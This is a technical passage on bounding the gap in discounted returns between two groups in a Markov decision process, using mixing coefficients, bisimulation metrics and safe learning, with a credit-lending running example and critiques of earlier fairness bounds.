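$$\tau_z = \max_{x,y}\; \tfrac12 \sum_{x'} \big|P_z(x' \mid x)-P_z(x' \mid y)\big|,$$

the largest distance between the next-step prospects of two people in different states. It is 0 if the present state has no effect on the next one and 1 if two people can be in states with no possible next state in common. In group B, people in good credit remain there with probability 0.9 and people in poor credit move there with probability 0.1, so $\tau_B = 0.8$. In group A the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so $\tau_A = 0.6$. With only two states, these are the factors by which each group's distance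 from its long-run level shrinks at each step.

Call the largest value of a function minus its smallest its span. Averaging a function over the next state multiplies its span by at most τ, and *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) proves that no smaller factor works for every function. Rewards have a span of at most $R$, so expected rewards $t$ steps ahead differ between present states by at most $\tau^t R$. Discounting and adding up gives

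$$\max_x V_z(x) - \min_x V_z(x) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\tau_z)^t R = \frac{R}{1-\gamma\tau_z}.$$

The same geometric series appears in Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, who use it to estimate how much a policy's value changes when the discount factor changes. The midpoint argument in the standard proof needs only the span of the values, so $1-\gamma\tau_z$ can replace one factor of $1-\gamma$:

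$$|J_0(\pi)-J_1(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|\,R}{2(1-\gamma\tau_z)} + \frac{\delta_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta_P\,R}{2(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\tau_z)}.$$

Using group B's coefficient lowers the bound for the running example from 18 to 6.43. The proof works with either group's values, so one can use the smaller coefficient, which here is group A's and gives a bound of 3.91.

Lobel and Parr's bound also gives 6.43 because, when the groups start alike and have the same rewards, it is the mixing bound with $1-\delta_P/2$ in place of τ. A group's mixing coefficient therefore tightens the bound only if it is below $1-\delta_P/2$. In the example $1-\delta_P/2$ is 0.8, so only A's coefficient helps.

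Using this bound doesn't require the full transition matrix. If every transition among $n$ states has probability at least $\eta$, any two people's next-state distributions overlap by at least $n\eta$, so $\tau$ is at most $1-n\eta$. For group B, which has two states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, this limit is 0.8, which equals the exact coefficient.

But τ can equal 1 even when people do recover. Suppose that credit scores have 20 levels and change by at most one level per step. Someone at the bottom and someone at the top then have no possible next level in common, so τ is 1, although over many steps their prospects may become almost identical. Feinberg and He state that τ is below 1 exactly when the process settles down at a uniform geometric rate from every starting state, and this example is an exception. The remedy is to calculate the coefficient over $n$ steps at a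 time. If it is $\tau^{(n)}$, the span of the values is at most

$$\frac{R\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})}{1-\gamma^n\tau^{(n)}}.$$

*Perturbation theory and uniform ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains* (2020) similarly uses Dobrushin's coefficient to bound how far apart two processes can get over many steps.

### An exact identity

The mixing bound still assumes that people are always in the state where the groups differ most. Weighting the differences by the time people spend in each state removes this assumption and gives the gap exactly:

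$$J_0-J_1 = \sum_x\big[\mu_0(x)-\mu_1(x)\big]V_1(x) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x d_0(x)\Big(r_0(x)-r_1(x)+\gamma\sum_{x'}\big[P_0(x' \mid x)-P_1(x' \mid x)\big]V_1(x')\Big).$$

Here $d_0(x)$ is the share of discounted time that group 0 spends in state $x$. The identity follows from subtracting the groups' value equations, this time with $V_1$ next to $P_0-P_1$. This gives $V_0-V_1 = g + \gamma P_0(V_0-V_1)$, where $g(x)$ is the expression in large round brackets. This is the value equation of a process with group 0's dynamics and reward $g$, so the average of $V_0-V_1$ over group 0's starting states is the discounted total of $g$, which is $\sum_x d_0(x)g(x)/(1-\gamma)$.

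In the running example, group A spends 30.4 percent of its discounted time in poor credit. There its members have an extra 0.2 chance of recovery, and at group B's values good credit is worth 3.57 more than poor credit. The gap is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\cdot 0.304\cdot 0.2\cdot 3.57 = 1.957.$$

Replacing 0.304 with 1 and 3.57 with 10 in the same product gives the standard bound of 18. This amounts to assuming that people are always in poor credit and that recovery is worth the largest possible return. Swapping the groups gives the same gap from different factors. Group B spends half its time in poor credit, and good credit is worth 2.17 more than poor credit at group A's values.

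| Bound | Information about dynamics | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | 10 | 100 |
| Standard | $\delta_P$ | 18 | 1,980 |
| Lobel and Parr | $\delta_P$ | 6.43 | 95.2 |
| Mixing, with B's coefficient | $\delta_P$, $\tau_B$ | 6.43 | 95.2 |
| Mixing, with A's coefficient | $\delta_P$, $\tau_A$ | 3.91 | 48.8 |
| Exact identity | Visitation of one group, values of the other | 1.957 | 24.4 |

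The identity is more useful for locating the gap than for calculating it, because it assigns part of the total to each state. Anyone who knows one group's visitation and rewards and the other's starting states and values could already calculate both returns and subtract. When information is incomplete, one can also combine the identity with the mixing bound. If records show that group A spends at most 40 percent of its discounted time in poor credit, the bound with B's coefficient falls from 6.43 to 2.57.

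Lear and Zhang also split a group gap exactly, but by comparing the policy with one that refuses everyone. Their direct effect comes from what decisions do for people immediately, and their delayed effect comes from the states people reach later. The rest, which they call spurious, is the gap that would exist if everyone were refused. Suppose loans in the running example don't affect credit. If people's reward counts loans, the whole gap of 1.957 is direct. If it counts steps in good credit, the gap is the same size but entirely spurious. In the exact identity, both gaps come from the different chances of recovery. A regulator would probably prefer Lear and Zhang's split for deciding who is responsible and the identity for deciding where to intervene.

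### When a bound is informative

Mixing matters most when γ is near 1. On the normalised scale, the dynamics term of the standard bound is $\gamma\delta_P R/(2(1-\gamma))$, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. With mixing, the term approaches $\delta_P R/(2(1-\tau))$ instead. This limit is below the trivial bound if $\delta_P/2$, the share of people whom the difference in dynamics moves to a different state at each step, is smaller than $1-\tau$, the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of people in different states.

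Certifying a small gap is harder than improving on the trivial bound. Suppose two groups differ only in dynamics, rewards are at most 1 and the normalised tolerance is 0.05. The standard bound certifies parity only if $\delta_P$ is at most 0.011 at γ = 0.9 and 0.001 at γ = 0.99. With a mixing coefficient of 0.6, these limits rise to 0.051 and 0.041. Estimating transition probabilities to within a tenth of a percentage point would take a lot of data, but estimating them to within a few percentage points is realistic.

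Mixing shrinks the term for starting states but not the reward term, since a difference in rewards can recur at every step. In the earlier variant where 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B start in good credit, the standard bound rises to 24, while the mixing bound with A's coefficient is 5.22 and the true gap is 3.68. If nobody leaves their starting state, τ is 1 and mixing doesn't help. In Chi and colleagues' example with two permanent states, the standard bound equals the true gap, because a person who starts in the worse state loses the full difference in reward at every step.

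These quantities depend on the policy. In the lending example of Satija and colleagues, the groups' dynamics differ only after a refusal, which lowers a disadvantaged applicant's score with probability $\nu$ but never lowers an advantaged applicant's. If a policy that ignores group membership approves applicants in state $x$ with probability $q(x)$, the difference in dynamics there is $2\nu(1-q(x))$. Approving more people therefore brings the groups' dynamics closer together, and approving everyone makes them identical. The largest difference over all actions is $\delta_P = 2\nu$, which is cruder but valid for every such policy.

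All of these bounds fare badly when small differences separate the next states completely. Suppose a refusal always costs a member of A 10 points and a member of B 11. They never reach the same score, so $\delta_P$ takes its largest value, 2, and the standard bound at γ = 0.9 is 90. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the error of a learned model by measuring how far apart the next states are instead of whether they coincide. For deterministic dynamics, its bound is

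$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest differences in reward and next state, and $L_r$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply rewards, next states and decisions respond to small changes. The product $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ plays the part of τ, and the bound requires γ times this product to be below 1. A lender with a cutoff score can't meet that condition, because one point can change a refusal into an approval, which makes $L_\pi$ infinite. Bisimulation metrics, which Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues adapt to groups, are another way to take the closeness of states into account.

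### The decomposition of Chi and colleagues

Chi and colleagues bound the gap by comparing where the groups end up, without comparing their transition probabilities. They measure the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ with an integral probability metric,

$$d_{\mathcal F}(p,q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\sum_x p(x)f(x)-\sum_x q(x)f(x)\Big|.$$

The integral probability metric between two distributions is the largest difference between their averages of any one function in a chosen class $\mathcal F$. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the metric is total variation, which is half the L1 distance. If $\mathcal F$ contains the functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance, the metric is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance people must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Adding functions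 to the class never makes the metric smaller.

Their main theorem allows each group to have its own policy $\pi_z$. It assumes that $\mathcal F$ contains each group's expected reward $\sum_a \pi_z(a \mid x)\,r_z(x,a)$ as a function of the state. Then

$$|J_0-J_1| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_{x,a}|r_0(x,a)-r_1(x,a)| + R\,\min_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_z}\|\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)-\pi_1(\cdot \mid x)\| + d_{\mathcal F}(d_0,d_1)\Big).$$

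The proof starts from the normalised gap, $\sum\lambda_0 r_0-\sum\lambda_1 r_1$, where $\lambda_z(x,a) = d_z(x)\pi_z(a \mid x)$. Adding and subtracting $\sum\lambda_0 r_1$ separates it into

$$\sum_{x,a}\lambda_0(r_0-r_1) + \sum_{x,a}(\lambda_0-\lambda_1)\,r_1.$$

The first sum is an average of reward differences, so it can't exceed the largest one. Adding and subtracting $\sum d_0\pi_1 r_1$ splits the second sum again:

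$$\sum_x d_0(x)\sum_a(\pi_0-\pi_1)\,r_1 + \sum_x\big(d_0(x)-d_1(x)\big)\sum_a\pi_1 r_1.$$

The part with $\pi_0-\pi_1$ is at most $R$ times the L1 distance between the policies, averaged over $d_0$. The other part is the difference between the averages of a function in $\mathcal F$ under $d_0$ and $d_1$, so it is at most $d_{\mathcal F}(d_0,d_1)$. Swapping the groups gives the same bound with the policy distance averaged over $d_1$, so the bound holds with the smaller average. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ converts the bound to the unnormalised scale.

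A variant in the paper's appendix stops after the first split. If $\mathcal F$ contains the reward functions themselves, then

$$|J_0-J_1| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_{x,a}|r_0(x,a)-r_1(x,a)| + d_{\mathcal F}(\lambda_0,\lambda_1)\Big).$$

This version needs no separate policy term because the shares $\lambda_z$ already include the actions. If both groups have the same reward function and $\mathcal F$ contains only that function, the bound equals the gap. A larger class loosens the bound but covers more reward functions, which helps when people disagree about how to measure benefit.

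The visitation distance isn't independent of the quantities in the standard bound. The balance equations for $d_0$ and $d_1$ imply

$$\|d_0-d_1\| \le \|\mu_0-\mu_1\| + \frac{\gamma\,\delta_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves an "occupancy simulation lemma" that likewise bounds differences in visitation in terms of differences in transitions. For two groups with the same reward and policy, substituting this inequality into the decomposition with total variation recovers the standard bound. The inequality is loose in the running example, where its right-hand side is 3.6 and the actual distance is 0.39.

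*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves that, under the same dynamics, similar policies lead to similar visitation, but a small visitation distance doesn't imply similar policies. For example, if loans don't affect credit, a bank that approves everyone and a bank that refuses everyone produce the same distribution of credit states. The main theorem therefore needs its policy term.

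### The missing factor

After each theorem, Chi and colleagues give a simplified form for groups with the same rewards. For the main theorem, where the policies must also be the same, it is

$$|J_0-J_1| \le d_{\mathcal F}(d_0,d_1).$$

The inequality is false because it omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The running example meets the conditions, because both groups have the same reward and policy, and $\mathcal F$ can contain every function with values between 0 and 1. Group A spends 69.6 percent of its discounted time in good credit and group B spends 50 percent, so $d_{\mathcal F}(d_A,d_B) = 0.196$. The gap is 1.957, ten times as large. The bound in the full theorem is $0.196/0.1$, which equals the gap before rounding. The simplified form of the variant omits the same factor and fails on the same example, since the distance between $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ is also 0.196.

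The error comes from mixing normalised and unnormalised quantities. Visitation shares include a factor of $1-\gamma$, which makes them sum to one (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The simplified forms would therefore be correct for the normalised gap, but Chi and colleagues use the unnormalised one.

Bringing the groups' visitation distributions together is still a sound idea despite the error. For a fixed γ the missing factor is a constant, so reducing the distance still lowers the correct bound, and a distance of zero still implies a gap of zero. But the error matters to anyone who uses the distance itself as a guaranteed bound on the gap. At γ = 0.99, a visitation distance of 0.05 allows a gap of 5 rather than 0.05.

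A more serious limitation is that the decomposition adds the sizes of its terms, so a policy difference that offsets a visitation difference makes the bound worse. In the earlier remedy at γ = 0.9, the lender approves 29 percent of B's applicants with poor credit, and these loans don't affect anyone's credit. This reduces the true gap by about three quarters, from 1.957 to 0.5. With total variation, the main theorem's bound rises from 1.957 to 3.73, because each group still visits the same states as before but the lender now treats the groups differently. The variant's bound stays at 1.957, so an auditor who relied on either bound would see no improvement.

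## Bounding the gap with a distance between states

Under total variation, two credit scores one point apart are no closer than two scores 300 points apart. A bisimulation metric makes two states close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are also close. This metric bounds the difference in expected reward between any two people, even if their groups never occupy the same states. Pairing up the members of the two groups then gives a bound on the return gap. Returns and gaps are still unnormalised.

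### States that behave alike

Bisimulation comes from computer science, where it identifies states of a system that an outside observer can't tell apart. In an MDP, two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives the example of a grid and an exact copy, with an agent that jumps between the two at random. The copy doubles the number of states, but each cell is bisimilar to its duplicate.

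Exact equivalence is too strict for comparing groups. In the running example, no state in group A is bisimilar to any state in group B. The poor-credit states differ because people recover with probability 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B, and the good-credit states differ because they lead to different poor-credit states. The same would be true if the recovery probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2999. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, raise this objection and replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

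$$d(s,t) = \max_a\Big(c_R\,|r(s,a)-r(t,a)| + c_T\,W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\,P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big)\Big).$$

Here $W_d$ is a distance between two distributions of next states. Ferns and colleagues suggest $c_R = 1-\gamma$ and $c_T = \gamma$, which puts $d$ on the normalised scale. Setting $c_R = 1$, as Castro does, gives the unnormalised scale. The distance $d$ between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and it bounds the difference between their optimal values. In *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions*, Ferns and Precup restate a 2011 version for continuous state spaces.

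Optimal values are the wrong quantity for parity because the lender maximises its own reward, not the people's. Suppose the two groups have identical rewards and dynamics, but the lender approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B. The metric compares the groups one action at a time, so the distance between them is zero, even though the return gap is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The distance can also be far too large. Castro describes two states with the same optimal value but different best actions, where the distance is as large as the optimal value. Castro addresses this by fixing a policy and averaging over its actions before comparing the states.

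### Pairing two distributions

The Wasserstein distance $W_d$, described earlier in terms of moving people, is also the lowest average distance that one can achieve by pairing the people in one distribution, $p$, with the people in another, $q$:

$$W_d(p,q) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \sum_{x,y}\lambda(x,y)\,d(x,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y \lambda(x,y) = p(x), \quad \sum_x \lambda(x,y) = q(y).$$

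The number $\lambda(x,y)$ is the share of pairs with one person in state $x$ and the other in state $y$. The constraints ensure that everyone in each distribution belongs to exactly one pair.

In the running example, a person in poor credit moves to good credit at the next step with probability 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B, and otherwise stays in poor credit. If we pair members of A with members of B so that their next states match as often as possible, both are in good credit in 10 percent of pairs and both are in poor credit in 70 percent. In the other 20 percent, A's member is in good credit and B's is in poor credit. If $d$ is 0 for equal states and 1 for different ones, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2, which is also the total variation distance. With other choices of $d$, the Wasserstein distance depends on the value of $d$ between the mismatched states.

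### The distance for a fixed policy

As before, let $r_z(x)$ and $P_z(x' \mid x)$ be group $z$'s expected reward and transition probabilities under a fixed policy. For a member of group 0 in state $x$ and a member of group 1 in state $y$, the distance satisfies

$$d(x,y) = |r_0(x)-r_1(y)| + \gamma\,W_d\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x),\,P_1(\cdot \mid y)\big).$$

This is the group-conditioned metric of Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues. They prove that such a distance exists (Theorem 1) and that two people's values never differ by more than the distance between the two people (Theorem 2). For both proofs, they make the group part of the state and apply Castro's results, which works because nobody changes group. Both results also have short direct proofs.

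Starting from $d_0 = 0$, repeatedly inserting the current estimate into the right-hand side gives $d_1, d_2, \dots$. If two candidate distances differ by at most $\eta$ on every pair of states, the pairing with the smallest average distance under one has an average distance at most $\eta$ larger under the other. Their Wasserstein distances therefore also differ by at most $\eta$, and after an update the candidates differ by at most $\gamma\eta$. When γ is below 1, the updates converge to a solution. This solution is unique, because an update would have to leave two different solutions unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem, which *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) uses for the fixed-policy metric. After $n$ updates the error is at most $\gamma^n R/(1-\gamma)$, so with γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, 88 updates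 bring it below 0.001.

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also allow γ = 1, where this argument fails. In the running example, the equation then has no finite solution. For two permanent states that give no reward, the equation reduces to $d = d$, which any number satisfies. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) constructs metrics for the undiscounted case and shows that they bound differences in total return when the returns are finite.

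The value bound follows by induction. Let $V^n_z(x)$ be the expected discounted reward over the first $n$ steps. The claim is that $|V^n_0(x)-V^n_1(y)| \le d_n(x,y)$ for every pair of states. Both sides are zero when $n = 0$. Suppose the claim holds for $n$, and let λ be the cheapest pairing of the two people's next states under $d_n$. Because λ includes each next state with the right probability,

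$$V^{n+1}_0(x)-V^{n+1}_1(y) = r_0(x)-r_1(y) + \gamma\sum_{x',y'}\lambda(x',y')\big[V^n_0(x')-V^n_1(y')\big].$$

Each difference in square brackets is at most $d_n(x',y')$ in absolute value. The right-hand side is therefore at most $|r_0(x)-r_1(y)| + \gamma W_{d_n}$, which is $d_{n+1}(x,y)$. Letting $n \to \infty$ gives $|V_0(x)-V_1(y)| \le d(x,y)$.

Castro proves the same bound through the dual form of the Wasserstein distance. This is the integral probability metric introduced earlier, taken over functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. Castro's statement of the problem also restricts these functions to values between 0 and 1. Ferns and colleagues can include this restriction because they scale rewards so that the relevant values stay in that range. On Castro's unnormalised scale, the restriction must be dropped. Otherwise, no distance in the running example could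 exceed 1.9, although some values there differ by 4.83.

The metric gives a much better bound in the earlier case where a refusal costs a member of A 10 points and a member of B 11. Suppose the lender refuses everyone and people's reward is the credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, divided by 1,000. Two people who start with the same score are then at most $t$ points apart after $t$ steps. At γ = 0.9 the distance between them is at most

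$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.9^t\,\frac{t}{1000} = 0.09,$$

whereas the standard bound is 90.

### Distances in the running example

In the running example, the minimum-distance pairing matches people in equal states as far as possible. Each distance is then the expected discounted number of steps at which exactly one member of the pair has a loan. For γ = 0.9, the table separates the steps at which only A's member has a loan from those at which only B's member does.

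| A's member starts in | B's member starts in | Steps with A ahead | Steps with B ahead | Difference in value | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | Good credit | 1.258 | 0 | 1.258 | 1.258 |
| Poor credit | Poor credit | 2.655 | 0 | 2.655 | 2.655 |
| Good credit | Poor credit | 4.829 | 0 | 4.829 | 4.829 |
| Poor credit | Good credit | 1.258 | 2.174 | 0.916 | 3.432 |

For three of the pairs, the distance equals the difference in value, because B's member never gets ahead. In the remaining pair, A's member starts in poor credit and B's in good credit. B's member leads at first, but A's member may take the lead later because A's members recover faster. The difference in value is one lead minus the other, which is 0.916, while the distance is their sum, 3.432.

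### Convergence does not make the distance small

Theorem 3 of Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues states that minimising the metric between members of different groups results in demographic parity. Their proof bounds the difference in value by the distance and then bounds the distance by ε. The second step relies on a theorem by Castro, which states that an estimate of the metric converges to the true metric if one keeps sampling pairs of transitions and updating the estimate.

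This doesn't justify the step, because convergence only brings the estimate close to $d$, which may itself be large. In Chi and colleagues' example where each group starts in a different permanent state, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 and 0 per step, the estimates of the distance between the two states are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, converging to 10. The return gap is also 10. Since the actions make no difference, no policy can reduce the distance below 10, so minimising it can't produce parity.

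Castro also states the sampling theorem only for deterministic MDPs, which excludes lending with uncertain repayment. The estimates in that theorem start at zero and never exceed the true metric, so stopping the calculation early makes the groups look more alike than they are.

Theorem 3 becomes correct if we add the condition that two people's values differ by at most ε whenever the minimised distance between them is at most ε. The distance must also use the people's actual reward. Bisimulator, the method of Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, adds a learned correction to the reward and then measures the distance on the corrected reward. In the example with two permanent states, a correction of 1 per step for group 1 would reduce the distance to zero, but group 1's members would still receive no actual reward.

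### From pairs of people to groups

Parity in returns compares averages over starting states, so a bound for two people has to become a bound for two groups. Let λ be any pairing of the groups' starting distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. Everyone belongs to exactly one pair, so the difference between the group returns is the average difference in value over the pairs:

$$|J_0-J_1| = \Big|\sum_{x,y}\lambda(x,y)\big[V_0(x)-V_1(y)\big]\Big| \le \sum_{x,y}\lambda(x,y)\,d(x,y).$$

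This holds for every pairing. The best one gives $|J_0-J_1| \le W_d(\mu_0,\mu_1)$.

In the running example, half of each group starts in each state. Pairing members of A and B who start in the same state gives a bound of (1.258 + 2.655)/2 = 1.957, which equals the true gap. Pairing those who start in opposite states gives 4.13, which is valid but loose. If 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B start in good credit, the best pairing gives 3.68, which also equals the true gap. If instead 20 percent of A and 80 percent of B start in good credit, B's early lead and A's later lead nearly cancel, so the true gap is only 0.23, but the bound is 2.84.

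The best pairing sometimes matches people in different states. In the earlier example, the bank lends only to members of group 0 in one permanent state and only to members of group 1 in the other. With γ = 0.9, pairing people in the same state gives a bound of 10. Pairing borrowers with borrowers and refused applicants with refused applicants gives a bound of zero, so the returns are equal.

Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, show that the metric is the smallest expected discounted sum of reward differences between the two members of a pair, over all allowed ways of coordinating their moves through the process. Each person must follow their own group's transition probabilities, and neither person's next state may depend on the other's future. They compute the metric with a linear program that has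 one variable for each combination of two current states and two next states, which makes 160,000 variables for 20 credit scores.

If we keep paired people in the same state for as long as their groups' distributions overlap, and assume the largest possible distance, $R/(1-\gamma)$, once they separate, we get exactly the bound derived earlier from Lobel and Parr's argument, which is 6.43 in the running example. The Wasserstein bound minimises over all pairings, including this one, so it is never worse. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) likewise uses total variation to bound distances between two MDPs with the same states.

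The exact metric requires both groups' full dynamics, and anyone who has those can calculate the return gap directly. An auditor can get by with less. Suppose a candidate distance $\hat d$ satisfies

$$\hat d(x,y) \ge |r_0(x)-r_1(y)| + \gamma\sum_{x',y'}\lambda(x',y')\,\hat d(x',y')$$

for every pair of states, using some pairing λ of their next states. Updating $\hat d$ can then only lower it, and the updates converge to $d$, so $\hat d$ is an upper bound on $d$. If the inequality fails by at most $\eta$, adding $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ to every distance restores it. This makes it possible to check approximations such as Castro's, which come from a neural network and needn't satisfy the basic properties of a distance. At γ = 0.99, however, a violation of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound.

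The metric also helps when γ is uncertain or there are many groups. A larger γ gives later differences more weight, so the distance at one discount factor bounds the unnormalised gap at every smaller one. For several groups, *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* proves a triangle inequality across separate MDPs, so the distance from A to C is at most the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. If each group is within ε/2 of a single reference group, any two groups are within ε of each other, so checking ten groups takes nine comparisons instead of 45.

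### When minimising the distance prevents parity

A small distance guarantees a small gap, but reducing the distance doesn't always reduce the gap. Return to the lender that approves a share $q$ of B's applicants with poor credit, keeps its other rules, and makes loans that don't affect anyone's credit. At γ = 0.9 the return gap is $|1.957 - 5q|$, so the lender can close it completely by approving 39 percent of these applicants. The Wasserstein bound is

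$$1.957\,(1-q) + 3.043\,q.$$

Here 1.957 is the discounted number of steps that a pair spends with A's member in good credit and B's in poor credit. A's member is ahead by $1-q$ at these steps. For another 3.043 discounted steps, both are in poor credit and B's member is ahead by $q$. Raising $q$ reduces the first difference and increases the second by the same amount, but pairs spend more discounted steps with both in poor credit, so the bound is lowest at $q = 0$.

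| Share of B's poor-credit applicants approved | Return gap | Wasserstein bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.957 | 1.957 |
| 29% | 0.50 | 2.27 |
| 39% | 0 | 2.38 |

A lender that chose $q$ to minimise the distance would thus leave the gap at 1.957, even though exact parity is possible. This is a stronger objection to Theorem 3 than the example with two permanent states, where no policy could achieve parity. The lender could reach a distance of zero by approving everyone in both groups, but that may cost far more than approving 39 percent of B's applicants with poor credit. The visitation bounds of Chi and colleagues did not reflect the benefit of the 39 percent policy for the same reason.

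It is also an advantage that the distance does not let differences offset each other. At each step, the gap between the groups' average rewards is at most the average difference within pairs, so the Wasserstein bound also bounds $\sum_t \gamma^t|\delta_t|$, the discounted sum of the sizes of the per-step gaps. A bank that lends only to A for five steps and only to B afterwards has a return gap of 1.81 at γ = 0.9 but a distance of 10. Someone who objects to late loans making up for early refusals might therefore prefer to limit the distance.

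### Matching by rank and averaging over visited states

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues use rank matching to pair people from corresponding quartiles, which may not minimize the average distance within pairs. If everyone belongs to exactly one pair, the bound still holds, but it can be loose. Suppose two identical groups have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the distance between two people is the difference in their scores. Random matching within quartiles gives an average distance of 1/12, although the gap is zero.

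A more serious problem is that the pairs come from visited states rather than starting states. The result therefore bounds the return gap between groups that start in the visited states, and that gap may be larger or smaller than the actual one. In the running example, pairing the groups' long-run populations gives 2.5, which is still an upper bound on the true gap of 1.957. But in the earlier case, both groups have A's dynamics and start in opposite states. Their long-run populations are identical, so the best pairing gives zero, while the return gap is 2.17. In the 10,000-step lending episodes, starting states make up very little of the data.

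Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also simplify the distance between next states by modeling them as normally distributed and using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root. This change alone could preserve the bound, because the 2-Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the ordinary Wasserstein distance, and *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* proves a value bound for metrics that use it. But that proof uses the metric itself as the distance between states, whereas Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues use the distance between the states' numerical features, such as credit points. Their result therefore bounds a difference in value only if one also knows how much value a point can add.

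Visited states can still give a valid bound if one weights them by discounted time and compares only immediate rewards. For any pairing λ of the groups' discounted visitation distributions $d_0$ and $d_1$,

$$|J_0-J_1| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{x,y}\lambda(x,y)\,|r_0(x)-r_1(y)|.$$

In the running example, the bound from the best pairing equals the true gap, as does the visitation bound of Chi and colleagues. Pairing visited states needs no distance between next states, because the visitation distributions already reflect where people go. Without the discount weights, the same average over long trajectories approaches 0.25 and bounds the gap in long-run average reward instead.

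## Keeping the gap within tolerance while a policy is learned

The linear programs described earlier require the transition probabilities. A lender that doesn't know them has to learn from its applicants, and it grants or refuses real loans under every policy it tries along the way. Learning methods for parity differ mainly in what they guarantee about those intermediate policies. Most of the methods below date from 2022 to 2024, and the strongest guarantee among them is for a finite horizon.

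### Fairness from the first episode

In 2023, Satija and colleagues gave an algorithm that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, keeps the return gap within ε in all $K$ episodes. In each episode, one person goes through $H$ steps under a single policy. The lender knows the groups' starting distributions but has to learn the rewards and transition probabilities.

The algorithm must start from a fair policy $\pi_0$ whose gap is at most a known $\varepsilon_0$ strictly below $\varepsilon$. Without one, the first episode could break the limit. In lending, the bank can start by approving everyone, because that policy's gap in loans is zero. It may earn the bank little, but the bank uses it only until it has enough data to try something better.

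After each episode, the algorithm updates its estimates and their margins of error. If it has seen an action in a state $N$ times at a given step, the margin is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\log\!\big(4|Z|^2|X|^2|A|HK/\delta\big)}{N}},$$

where $|Z|$, $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of groups, non-group states and actions. The algorithm then computes two versions of each group's return, one with every reward raised by $(1+|Z||X|H)\beta$ and one with every reward lowered by the same amount. The 1 covers errors in the reward. The rest covers errors in the transitions, since each of the $|Z||X|$ next-state probabilities may be off by β and a next state can be worth up to $H$. (Nobody changes group, so $|X|H$ would be enough.)

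Call the raised return $J^+$ and the lowered one $J^-$. The algorithm allows a policy only if

$$J_i^+(\pi) - J_j^-(\pi) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every ordered pair of groups } i \ne j.$$

When the margins are valid, group $i$'s true return is at most $J_i^+$ and group $j$'s is at least $J_j^-$, so the true gap is within ε whenever the cautious gap $J_i^+ - J_j^-$ is. Suppose the estimated returns are 5.2 for A and 4.6 for B, each accurate to within 0.3. The estimated gap is 0.6, but the cautious gap is 5.5 − 4.3 = 1.2, which exceeds a tolerance of 1, so the policy fails.

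Learning algorithms often use only optimistic estimates, which lead them to try actions whose value is uncertain. With a parity constraint, this would allow policies that are fair only if the most favourable guess about the world is correct. Satija and colleagues present the mixture of optimism for one group and pessimism for the other as the main change from earlier methods for constrained MDPs, which needed only pessimism. The mixture is ordinary pessimism about a single total if we use the signed reward introduced earlier, which counts A's rewards as positive and B's as negative.

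The algorithm uses a linear program to pick the allowed policy with the highest optimistic estimate of the decision-maker's reward. It stays with $\pi_0$ as long as the cautious gap of $\pi_0$ exceeds $(\varepsilon+\varepsilon_0)/2$.

Regret is the total reward that the decision-maker loses over all $K$ episodes, compared with using the best fair policy from the start. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

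$$\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0}\sqrt{|Z|^3|X|^3|A|K} \;+\; \frac{H^5|Z|^5|X|^3|A|}{\min\{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0,\,(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2\}}.$$

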